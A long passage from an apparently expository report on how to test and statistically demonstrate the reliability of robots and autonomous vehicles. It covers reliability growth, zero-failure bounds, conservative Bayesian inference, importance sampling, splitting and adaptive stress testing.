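At 1,000 hours the failure rate is about 0.019 per hour, or one failure every 53 hours. The current mean time between failures always equals the cumulative mean divided by β, so a team that quotes only the cumulative figure understates the current reliability of a robot that is improving.

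The model also helps with planning. On the same curve, the current mean would reach 100 hours only after about 4,900 hours of testing, nearly five times the total needed to reach 53 hours. If a company has promised 100 hours by the spring and has two robots to test, it can work out early that it will probably miss the date.

To fit the model to a test of fixed length T, engineers record the time tᵢ of each of the n failures and calculate

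β = n ÷ (ln(T/t₁) + ln(T/t₂) + … + ln(T/tₙ))

λ = n ÷ T^β

This works best when a machine improves gradually through many modest repairs, the conditions stay similar and the team counts failures the same way throughout. A large software update breaks the assumption of gradual change because it can alter a robot's behaviour in hundreds of situations at once.

Suppose the robot in the example receives a bad update at 1,000 hours and starts failing every 20 hours. Over the next 100 hours it fails five times, whereas the old curve predicts about two failures. If the engineers refit the model to all 37 failures, β is about 0.65, which still indicates improvement, and the estimated current mean time between failures is about 45 hours instead of the true 20. The 1,000 hours of data from before the update outweigh the 100 hours from after it, so engineers should start a new count after any update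 that could substantially change the robot's behaviour.

The model also breaks down for rare failure modes, but less visibly. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours has a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 hours of testing, so it barely affects the curve. As with the delivery robot's stalls in the first section, engineers can get an encouraging β by fixing common failures while the chance of a fatal accident stays the same. The next section covers what a team can conclude when it has seen no failures of a particular kind.

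### Deciding whether to go under the ice

In 2005 the survey vehicle Autosub2 was lost in Antarctica beneath 250 metres of ice, 15 kilometres inside the edge of the ice shelf. According to Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), the inquiry recommended that operators of such vehicles develop a risk management strategy and analyse reliability before future Autosub campaigns. By then scientists had funding to take Autosub2's successor, Autosub3, under Antarctic ice.

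Counting losses could not give an estimate of the risk to the underwater vehicle Autosub3, because it had not been lost, but there was a record of everything that had gone wrong on its earlier missions. For *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) asked eight experts to estimate the probability that each of 63 faults and incidents would lead to the loss of the vehicle. *Results of Expert Judgments* (Griffiths, 2009) describes an exercise in which ten independent experts and three from inside the organisation judged 67 faults for operation in open water, near the coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf.

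The consequences of a failure depend heavily on the environment. A buoyant vehicle that loses power in open water floats to the surface, where a ship can collect it, but under an ice shelf the same fault leaves it trapped against the ice.

To turn these judgments into a survival curve, Brito and colleagues used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. In simplified form, the probability of surviving to distance x is

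S(x) = (1 − p₁/n₁) × (1 − p₂/n₂) × … for every fault at or before x

where p is the experts' estimated probability of loss from a fault and n is the number of past missions that got at least as far as the point where it occurred. In medicine, p would be 1 for each death. Here each fault counts as a fraction of a loss. The following invented example has four faults.

| Distance at which the fault occurred | Missions that got that far | Experts' probability of loss | Survival to this distance |
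|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 20 | 50% | 97.5% |
| 3 km | 15 | 45% | 94.6% |
| 12 km | 10 | 20% | 92.7% |
| 28 km | 5 | 10% | 90.8% |

If operators sent this vehicle straight under the ice for 25 kilometres, the estimated risk of losing it would be 7.3%. But the two most dangerous faults occurred in the first three kilometres, so operators could first run a five-kilometre test in open water, where they could recover the vehicle, and send it under the ice only if nothing went wrong. The mission would then cover kilometres five to 30, and its estimated risk would be 1 − 0.908/0.946, or about 4%.

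Engineers can thus use a survival curve to choose a test distance as well as to estimate risk. The test helps in this example only because the faults come early, as they would if caused by poor assembly or mistakes in dive preparation. If most faults came from batteries running down or parts wearing out, the test would use up some of the vehicle's safest kilometres.

The curve depends heavily on the experts' estimates, and too few vehicles have disappeared under ice to check those estimates properly. The curve may also overstate the risk because the record behind it includes faults that engineers have since repaired, or understate it because the record leaves out faults that have never occurred, such as one that only the conditions under a particular glacier would cause.

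Autosub3 went under the Pine Island Glacier in early 2009 and came back. Its return was weak evidence that the risk estimate was right, because a vehicle with a 30% risk of loss would probably have come back too.

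## What testing can prove about rare failures

A record without failures sets an upper limit on how often a robot fails, but the limit falls slowly as trials accumulate. If Autosub3 had gone under Antarctic ice 20 times and come back every time, its operators still could not have ruled out a 13% risk of losing it on the next trip. For catastrophic failures, the limit usually stays far above any rate that people would accept.

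### The limit after a clean run

If a robot fails each trial with probability p, and no trial affects another, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the limit, engineers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 trials this gives 13.9%. If the true probability were any higher, a clean run would have been less than 5% likely, so engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the probability is no higher. For larger numbers of trials, the formula is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials the limit is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. For a robot that works continuously, the limit after t hours without a failure is 3/t failures per hour.

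The surgical robot successfully clipped and cut all eight pig gallbladders in its trial, but by this formula it could still fail on as many as 31% of organs.

One failure during the trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. A team that sees one failure therefore needs nearly 60% more trials to support the same claim.

### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A company would have to run its cars for 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least that safe. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years. Other goals take even longer, but injuries and crashes are common enough to measure much sooner.

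| Goal, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

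Even the 275-million-mile figure is optimistic, because it assumes no deaths. Cars as safe as the average American driver would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and cars five times as safe would still have only a 55% chance.

When Kalra and Paddock were writing, they knew of no fleet with as many as 100 cars, and Google's had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. A fleet of 2,000 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 275 million miles in less than three years but would need 110 years to cover 11 billion. The death rate for human drivers would also change in the meantime. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

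A company might therefore use injuries and crashes as a guide to deaths. That works only if its cars' crashes are about as likely to kill as those of human drivers, and they may not be. For example, a car might never bump another in a queue but fail, once in many million miles, to see someone lying in the road. It could have an excellent crash record but a poor record on deaths.

### Failure modes that survive repair

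Engineers normally repair failures as they find them, so a robot might become safe even if nobody can prove it. How much these repairs improve safety depends on which failure modes appear during the trials.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot has a failure mode that occurs once in 50,000 encounters with people, such as driving into someone who has collapsed on the floor. The chance of it appearing at least once in 10,000 encounters is

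1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000 = 18%

The team would probably finish the trial without knowing this failure mode exists. Rare failure modes also add up. If the robot had 100 of them, equally rare, it would fail about once in 500 encounters. The team would discover about 18 of the 100 during the trial, and even if engineers repaired all 18 perfectly, the robot would still fail about once in 610 encounters.

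Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), calculated how much risk this kind of testing can leave behind. They assumed that engineers repair each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure, that a repair doesn't affect the other faults, and that the system's use stays the same. A failure mode with rate λ then has a probability of e^(−λT) of not appearing in T hours of testing. Its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is

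λe^(−λT)

The following table applies this to five invented failure modes and 10,000 hours of testing.

| Average time between failures from this mode | Chance that testing misses it | Expected failures per million hours, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | almost 0% | 10,000 → 0 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 1,000 → 0.05 |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 100 → 37 |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 10 → 9 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 1 → 0.99 |

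Testing almost eliminates the common failure modes because they are nearly certain to appear. The rarest one nearly always survives, but it causes few failures. The largest remaining contribution comes from the mode that occurs on average once in 10,000 hours, which is the length of the test. In general, λe^(−λT) is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. No failure mode can leave more than this, whatever its rate, so for N failure modes

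expected failure rate after testing ≤ N/(eT)

If a robot has 100 failure modes, 10,000 hours of testing can guarantee an average of only about 272 hours between failures, even if every repair is perfect. Guaranteeing an average of 10,000 hours would take about 368,000 hours of testing, or 42 years with one robot running continuously.

The guarantee is deliberately pessimistic, because a robot would do this badly only if all 100 failure modes had the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates were spread evenly over five powers of ten, the result would be about four times better, or roughly 1,150 hours in this example. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive a less pessimistic limit for rates that form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Their 1996 paper also compares the original limit with records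 from telephone switches, which sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than the limit guaranteed.

For the switches, however, the researchers estimated N by adding 50% to the number of faults already found. A team that wants a guarantee in advance has to estimate N before testing. For conventional software, engineers can base this estimate on the length of the code, but it is unclear how they would count the failure modes of a neural network.

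### Why severity makes it worse

Testing removes failure modes according to how often they occur, regardless of how much harm they do. In the table above, it cuts total failures by more than 99%, from 11,111 to 47 per million hours. But if the rarest mode kills someone, and the team scores it as 100,000 times as severe as any of the others, the robot's risk falls by only 11%. The share of failures that are fatal rises from about one in 11,000 to about one in 47.

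Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give a reason not to spend too much effort on rare faults. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults would have little effect on the overall failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that tests built around unusual situations might find mostly such faults, while ordinary driving tends to reveal the ones that matter in operation.

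This argument is good if all failures do similar harm, but much weaker if some of the rare ones kill, particularly in a large fleet. If 5,000 robots ran continuously with a fault that causes one failure per 5,000 years of operation, the fleet would have about one such failure a year.

### Proving very high reliability

The problem is most severe for systems that must almost never fail. Engineers often design critical airliner systems for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/t rule, proving that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand machines running continuously. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that statistical methods cannot measure the reliability of software that lives depend on, and that reliability growth models still require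 excessive testing.

Engineers might try to reduce the testing needed by combining two less reliable programs. Suppose two teams separately write software to detect people, and each program misses a person once in 10,000 encounters. If the programs fail independently, both will miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. Engineers could then test each program in tens of thousands of encounters instead of testing the pair in hundreds of millions.

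But Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. If both programs tend to fail when there is glare on a wet floor, for example, the second might fail in one of every ten cases where the first does. They would then fail together once in 100,000 encounters, a thousand times more often than the engineers calculated. To rule this out, the engineers would have to count joint failures, which takes as much testing as treating the pair as a single system.

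Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, distinguish between building an extremely reliable system and demonstrating that it is reliable, and consider demonstration the more common obstacle. A robot might therefore be safe enough without anyone being able to know it. Standards writers face the same difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, while accepting that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

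Many robots don't need to be as reliable as an airliner. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) say that matching the average German driver would mean fewer than one accident in 100,000 hours. By the 3/t rule, a company could demonstrate this with 300,000 accident-free hours, which 100 cars driving continuously could complete in about four months. Popov and colleagues still consider proof by driving alone impractical, because they expect the real target to be stricter and because test driving costs money and may endanger the public. They think a company needs good reasons for confidence before it collects extensive driving data. Simulation can supply some of those reasons with far fewer runs, using methods covered in the next section.

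### Adding evidence from before the trials

Bayesian inference is the usual way to combine earlier evidence with trial results. Before the trials, an assessor uses a probability distribution, called a *prior*, to describe how plausible each failure rate seems, then updates it with the results. The prior can largely determine the conclusion. If the assessor treats every failure rate as equally plausible, a robot that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one. With a sufficiently optimistic prior, the same record could appear to support almost any reliability claim.

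*Conservative Bayesian inference* limits this freedom. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, so the assessor calculates the lowest confidence that any of them would give. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) provided an early basis for this approach.

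Suppose an assessor wants to be 95% confident that a kitchen robot drops a hot pan in no more than one of 10,000 attempts. Bench tests and experience with similar robots already support 90% confidence that it does so in no more than one of 100,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 100,000 and the remaining 10% just above one in 10,000, because a robot that only narrowly misses the requirement is the hardest unacceptable robot to expose. After n attempts without a drop,

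confidence = 0.9A ÷ (0.9A + 0.1B)

where A = (1 − 1/100,000)^n is the better robot's chance of a clean run, and B = (1 − 1/10,000)^n is the worse robot's. Confidence reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean attempts, compared with 30,000 under the 3/n rule. If the earlier evidence supported only 50% confidence, the assessor would need about 32,700, so such weak evidence would save no testing at all.

The 95% means something different in each method. Under the 3/n rule, it is how often the method gives a correct limit, while in the conservative calculation it is a degree of belief that depends on the initial 90%. If the bench tests used dry handles and a restaurant's handles are greasy, the 90% may be wrong, and the calculation won't correct it.

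### What one failure does to confidence

Suppose the robot drops the pan on its next attempt. To continue, the assessor also needs evidence about the lowest drop rate such a robot could have. If that rate is one in 10 million, the lowest confidence the assessor can justify falls from 95% to about 2%. The robot then needs roughly 68,000 more attempts without a drop to return to 95%, eight times as many as it needed before the drop.

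Confidence falls so steeply because the assessor's evidence allows that a good robot might almost never drop a pan. If so, a dropped pan strongly suggests that this robot is not a good one. Without a lower limit on the drop rate, confidence would fall to zero and never recover.

In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* extended the method to software that can fail in two ways. Its example is a self-driving car's safety monitor, which checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when a movement is safe or by allowing a dangerous one. The assessor is initially 90% confident that the monitor makes no more than about one error in 9 billion decisions.

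As long as the monitor makes no errors, it doesn't matter whether the assessor distinguishes between the two types. After a single error, it matters a great deal:

- If the records don't identify the type of error, a modest amount of further error-free operation restores 95% confidence.
- If the records identify the type, and the assessor has a separate lower limit for how rare each type could be, recovery can take far longer. After 900 billion correct decisions and one error, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as when the type is unknown.
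- If the records identify the type, but the assessor has a lower limit only for both types combined, confidence falls to zero permanently. The evidence had allowed for a good monitor that never makes that type of error.

Missing information can therefore make an assessor more confident, even with a method designed to be conservative, so a company could benefit from keeping vague records. To prevent this, Salako and Muhammad calculate the confidence for every possible combination of errors and use the lowest result. Two unidentified errors, for example, could be two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each.

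The permanent fall to zero reflects the most sceptical position that the evidence allows, and Salako and Muhammad don't suggest that an assessor should hold it. A sensible response would be to look for better evidence about each type of error before giving up on the monitor. Salako and Muhammad also use illustrative numbers and assume that somebody has classified every decision correctly. That is difficult when the monitor brakes, because nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't.

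### Related trials, new software and bad repairs

The 3/n rule applies only when trials are independent. If the hospital robot makes 1,000 trips over 20 days without a failure, the rule gives a limit of 0.3%. But if failures depend mainly on conditions that last all day, such as a newly polished floor, the team has closer to 20 independent trials, and the limit is nearer 13.9%.

Salako and Muhammad also calculated how much confidence a clean record justifies when an assessor doubts that the decisions are independent. As the monitor's clean record grows, the lowest justifiable confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean run could mean that the monitor is good, or that easy conditions have persisted. More operation under the same conditions can't show which is true, so the team would do better to vary them.

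These calculations also assume that the software stays the same. Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only between significant updates. Improving a robot therefore conflicts with proving it reliable, because engineers have to change the software to fix a failure but leave it unchanged to build up a failure-free record. If a team updates its robot after every 1,000 hours of operation, no version gets more than 1,000 hours of testing, so the limit on any one version's failure rate never falls below three failures per 1,000 hours.

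Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference so that some evidence from a robot's previous version can be applied to the updated one. To use this extension, an assessor needs good grounds for believing that the update did not make the robot worse. That can be hard to establish for a retrained control policy, because retraining can make a robot worse, as in the drink-can task described earlier.

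The N/(eT) limit allows updates but assumes perfect repairs. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if engineers can correct a fault only after it has caused d failures, the limit becomes Nd/(eT). If d is 3, the 272 hours in the earlier example fall to 91.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, which is tested only from then on. Suppose engineers make a bad repair 100 hours before the end of the 10,000-hour test. The new fault could cause up to one failure every 272 hours, the same rate the limit allows for all 100 original failure modes combined. The danger falls as testing continues. In one of Bishop and Bloomfield's data sets, a fault introduced by a correction caused a failure much sooner than the limit predicted, but it had little effect on later reliability. A team that makes its last repairs just before release would have no further testing to reveal faults those repairs introduced.

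All of this also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which a later section examines.

### When every robot has the same fault

Robots that run the same software have the same faults. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) warned the US Department of Defense that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time. An average failure rate does not reveal these *common-cause failures*.

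Suppose a company has 1,000 warehouse robots, and each one stops unexpectedly about once in 1,000 days. If they stop independently, staff will have about one robot to restart each day, and more than five will stop on the same day only about once every four or five years. If a shared fault causes all the stops, the whole fleet might run for 1,000 days without a stop and then all stop on the same day. Each robot's mean time between failures is the same in both cases, but staff who can restart five robots a day could not cope with a thousand.

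The harm may also grow faster than the number of robots. One stopped robotaxi can delay an ambulance, but a hundred stopped in the same district could block every route to the hospital. A power cut in San Francisco, covered in a later section, stranded many robotaxis at once.

A large fleet accumulates operating hours quickly, but those hours provide more evidence about some kinds of failure than others. If 1,000 robots run continuously for a 30-day month, they accumulate 720,000 robot-hours of exposure to people, doors and kerbs, but only one month of exposure to events that could affect them all, such as a power cut, a network failure or a date-related software error. After a year without such an event, the 3/t rule still gives an upper bound of three a year, and adding more robots in the same city would not lower it.

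A company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few robots first. Salako and Muhammad describe a related approach, in which a company expands its fleet in stages as safe operation justifies more confidence. Neither precaution helps if the fault is already in every robot and nothing has triggered it yet. Running different software on half the fleet might help, but only if the two versions don't share the same weakness, and Butler and Finelli warned against assuming that. To find out how the fleet copes with a power cut, the company could simulate one or disconnect some of its robots from the network at a closed site, instead of waiting for a power cut in service.

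## Searching for rare failures on purpose

A team that can't wait for a rare failure can search for it, usually in simulation. The team may want to find failures so that engineers can fix them, or to estimate how often failures will happen in use to help decide whether the robot is ready. It can easily mistake success at one of these goals for success at the other.

Zhao and colleagues compare these aims to debug testing and acceptance testing in software engineering. In debug testing, engineers can choose any situation that seems likely to cause trouble, but in acceptance testing they have to choose situations in proportion to how often the robot will meet them, or correct the results if they don't. Suppose engineers test a delivery robot on the 200 hardest kerbs they can devise and it fails at 60. They now have 60 failures to investigate, but they can't conclude that the robot will fail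 at 30% of the kerbs it meets in use. To work out that rate, they would also need to know how common such hard kerbs are.

### What ordinary simulation would cost

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate ordinary operation, with every event as likely as it is in reality, and count the failures. If the true probability of failure is p and engineers simulate n runs, the typical error of their estimate, as a fraction of p, is

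relative error = √((1 − p) ÷ (n × p))

For rare failures, the relative error of the estimated failure rate is almost exactly one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the robot fails once in a million runs, that means 100 million runs. Showing only that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take 3 million runs without a failure, by the 3/n rule.

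Detailed simulators are too slow for this. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a driving simulator from the University of Michigan, reports about 6,000 test episodes in 936 hours on rented servers. At that pace, 100 million episodes would take nearly 1,800 years. More servers would help, but the team would have to repeat the tests after every substantial change to the software.

### Importance sampling

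In importance sampling, engineers make dangerous conditions more common in simulation than they are in reality, then give each failure less weight to compensate.

Imagine a hospital robot that hits someone only if a person steps out from behind a door, which happens on one trip in 1,000, while the floor is wet, which it is on one trip in 100. When both happen, the robot fails to stop one time in ten, so its true probability of a collision is one in a million per trip. The engineers could estimate it as follows:

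1. They simulate 10,000 trips in which each condition occurs half the time, independently of the other.
2. Both conditions occur on about 2,500 trips, and the robot hits the person on about 250 of them.
3. They give each collision a weight equal to the real probability of its conditions divided by their simulated probability. This *likelihood ratio* is (1/1,000 × 1/100) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2) = 0.00004.
4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of trips. The result is 250 × 0.00004 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million.

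In general, the estimator is

estimated failure probability = [f(x₁)w(x₁) + f(x₂)w(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)w(xₙ)] ÷ n

w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x)

where x stands for all the random events in a run, f(x) is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is the probability of those events in real use, and q(x) is their probability in the simulation. In the hospital example, about 3,900 trips would be enough for an error of 10%.

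The estimate is right on average only if every kind of failure that can happen in reality can also happen in the simulation. If the engineers simulated only wet floors, they would miss any collision on a dry one. Simulating very few dry floors can also make the estimate unreliable. If only one simulated trip in 10,000 had a dry floor, a single collision on such a trip would have a weight of about 20 and raise the estimate from one in a million to about one in 500. Most sets of 10,000 trips would contain no such collision and give an estimate that was too low.

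To prevent this, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw some runs from the dangerous conditions and the rest from ordinary operation. If a share α of the runs comes from the dangerous conditions, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), so an even split limits the weights to 2. To find these conditions, they first train a quick statistical model to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. They choose new tests for the model mostly near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, where its predictions are least certain.

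The method was tested in simulation on a car braking behind another car and on a drone that had to stay below 1.5 metres and, after the first second, above 0.92 metres. For the car, the targeted estimates converged on the correct value much faster than ordinary sampling did. For the drone, a million targeted runs gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure rate. Ordinary sampling gave an upper limit of 1.43%, and the true rate was about 1.37%. The gain was small partly because the statistical model missed some of the failures.

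Neither failure was very rare, since even the car collided from 0.85% of its starting conditions. Dietrich and colleagues could therefore check the answers with 100 million ordinary runs, but their results don't show how well the method would work on one-in-a-million failures. DNV employs one of the researchers, and its *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the drone result as a tighter bound but doesn't specify how much tighter.

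### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. For the hospital robot, engineers could measure progress towards a collision by the distance to the nearest person, with levels at 2 metres, 1 metre, 50 centimetres, 25 centimetres, 10 centimetres and contact.

They begin with 1,000 ordinary trips. If the robot comes within 2 metres of someone on 100 of them, the engineers save the state of the simulator at each of those moments. They then start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with different random events from that point on. If 100 of these come within 1 metre, the engineers save those states in turn, and so on until contact. The estimate is the product of the six conditional probabilities:

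0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = one in a million

This takes 6,000 runs, most of which cover only part of a trip. If all the runs were independent, the error would be about 23%, and reducing it to 10% would take around 32,000 runs. The real error would be larger because runs that start from the same saved state share a history.

Engineers don't have to alter probabilities or calculate weights for this method, but they do need a good measure of progress towards failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the method's efficiency in practice depends strongly on where engineers put the levels. Distance alone can be a misleading measure. A robot creeping past a nurse at 30 centimetres is probably safe, while one speeding towards her from 3 metres may not be. Engineers who measure only distance will keep copying the slow robot and discard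 the fast one. The method also helps little with failures that give no warning, such as a camera that suddenly stops detecting glass.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, let a second program control the disturbances in a simulation, such as wind, sensor errors and the movements of other people. This adversary uses reinforcement learning to find disturbances that make the system fail. Its score for each run has three parts:

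- At every step, it gets the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so unlikely disturbances cost it more.
- If the run ends in a failure, it gets a fixed reward.
- If the run ends without a failure, it gets a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the system was from failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence with the highest score among those that end in failure is the most likely one. An adversary testing the hospital robot might find two ways to cause a collision. One requires three simultaneous sensor errors, a one-in-a-billion event, and the other requires a wet floor and a person stepping out, a one-in-100,000 event. The adversary would learn to use the second, which scores higher.

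Without this preference for likely events, the adversary could make almost any system fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into another car's lane too late for any driver to avoid it. They used the method to look for near-collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and reported their results to its developers. They also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for failures that occur in only one. This could help with regression testing after an update.

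Adaptive stress testing doesn't estimate how often the system fails. The most likely failure sequence might have a probability of one in 100 million, but if 10,000 slightly different sequences are nearly as likely, failures could happen almost once in 10,000 runs. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Their score also treats all failures as equally bad, so the search would rank a likely brush against someone's sleeve above a less likely blow that broke their hip. Engineers can change what counts as a failure, and *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) mentions near misses as one possible target.

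### Driving among adversaries

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues at Michigan applied importance sampling to whole stretches of driving. They surrounded a simulated self-driving car with other cars that normally behaved like the human drivers in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of these cars might attempt a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. A neural network learned to set the probability of such a manoeuvre at each moment to minimise the variance of the final estimate. Since most driving is uneventful, the researchers trained the network only on critical moments, leaving out more than 99% of the time steps.

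To measure the crash rate to within 30% on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane motorway, ordinary simulation needed 190 million tests, while the adversarial traffic needed an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. These figures count tests and appear to leave out the computation used to train the network.

To check the method, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million ordinary tests, in which the car crashed about once in 6.3 million. In the adversarial traffic it crashed about once in 310 tests. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the margin of error, as did the mix of crash types and the impact speeds. This is the right check, though few teams have the resources to run that many tests. But the ordinary tests produced only about 37 crashes, too few to show that the method is accurate for each type of crash.

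Finding more failures does not guarantee an accurate estimate of how often they occur. In an unsuccessful version of the method, the network learned from its own latest manoeuvres. It caused more and more crashes during training but ended up underestimating the crash rate. The researchers avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed set of manoeuvres.

The paper's largest claim, that testing can be 100,000 times faster, comes from tests on two physical tracks, where a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual cars. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million ordinary tests on each. Nobody could have driven a real car through 20 million tests, so the comparison must rest on calculation. The precision is also uncertain with so few tests, because if a rare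 type of crash with a large weight happened not to occur, the estimate would look more precise than it was.

The Michigan researchers have since tested a newer version, Autoware Universe, in a simulated town. *TeraSim* reported 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The crash rate fell by 28%, but its ratio to the human rate roughly halved, mostly because the human benchmark rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles.

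Software that crashes every 330 miles doesn't need accelerated testing, because an ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The accelerated tests were more useful for finding failures. For example, Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it.

Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware 14 prepared tests resembling a driving exam, and it passed six. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it had a collision in 79% of cases in which someone crossed elsewhere. The researchers deliberately chose more of the high-risk cases, so the 79% is not an estimate of the collision rate on real roads.

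### RoboVAST's broad sweep

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) applies guided search to the neural networks that steer mobile robots. In *ROBOVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) instead built a framework that works through a large set of situations chosen in advance, regardless of earlier results.

Researchers tested a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, with its standard navigation software on five indoor maps. They varied the route, sensor noise, obstacles and one software setting, which gave 5,480 configurations, and planned 20 runs of each. The tests covered 1,873 kilometres and 1,800 hours of simulated operation, but took only about seven hours on a cluster of up to 1,920 processors.

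| What the tests measured | Successful runs | Failed runs | Success rate | Share of failures from configurations that failed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How closely the robot followed the best path | 31,714 | 609 | 98.1% | 35% |
| Whether it kept track of its position with degraded sensors | 26,041 | 5,409 | 82.8% | 33% |
| Whether it kept a safe distance from obstacles | 15,901 | 10,065 | 61.2% | 94% |

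Repeating the runs separates consistent failures from occasional ones. Nearly all the obstacle failures came from configurations in which the robot failed every time, typically with many obstacles or with one that appeared in its path. Failures with degraded sensors more often came from configurations in which the robot failed only some of the time.

Failures clustered at corners, in doorways and near walls, and were rare in open areas and straight corridors. The robot passed through some places often without failing, so the number of visits alone doesn't explain the pattern. A guided search might have found the worst doorway sooner, but engineers would have learned less about where the robot performs well.

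The obstacle tests counted a failure whenever the robot entered a safety margin, so the 39% of runs that failed were not all collisions. The table also includes only 89,739 of the 109,600 runs expected from 5,480 configurations with 20 runs each. Most of the missing runs are presumably startup failures, in which the robot stopped working before it moved. Pasch and colleagues left these out because they don't relate to navigation. But about 31% of the planned obstacle runs are missing, compared with 11% of the path-following runs. If startup failures were more common in crowded scenes, leaving them out could have distorted the success rate.

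These rates also don't predict how often the robot would fail in a real building, because obstacles appeared far more often in the sweep than they would in a real corridor. Suppose a robot fails on 90% of trips when a box appears in front of it and on 1% of other trips. A sweep with equal numbers of both kinds of trip gives a failure rate of about 46%, but if boxes appear on one real trip in 100, the real rate is about 2%. Zhao and colleagues point out that engineers can use prepared scenarios to estimate the real rate if they know how common each situation is and weight the results accordingly.

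This kind of sweep is also poor at finding rare failures within a configuration. If the robot fails in 1% of runs of one configuration, there is an 82% chance that all 20 runs will succeed.

### Failures that a search can't see

Like any simulated trial, a search can't find a failure caused by something the simulator leaves out. The 2023 experiment varied the traffic and the roads but not the weather, which Feng and colleagues say researchers could add by collecting the relevant data. In *TeraSim*, the simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects and the colours of the traffic lights, so Autoware could not fail by overlooking a pedestrian.

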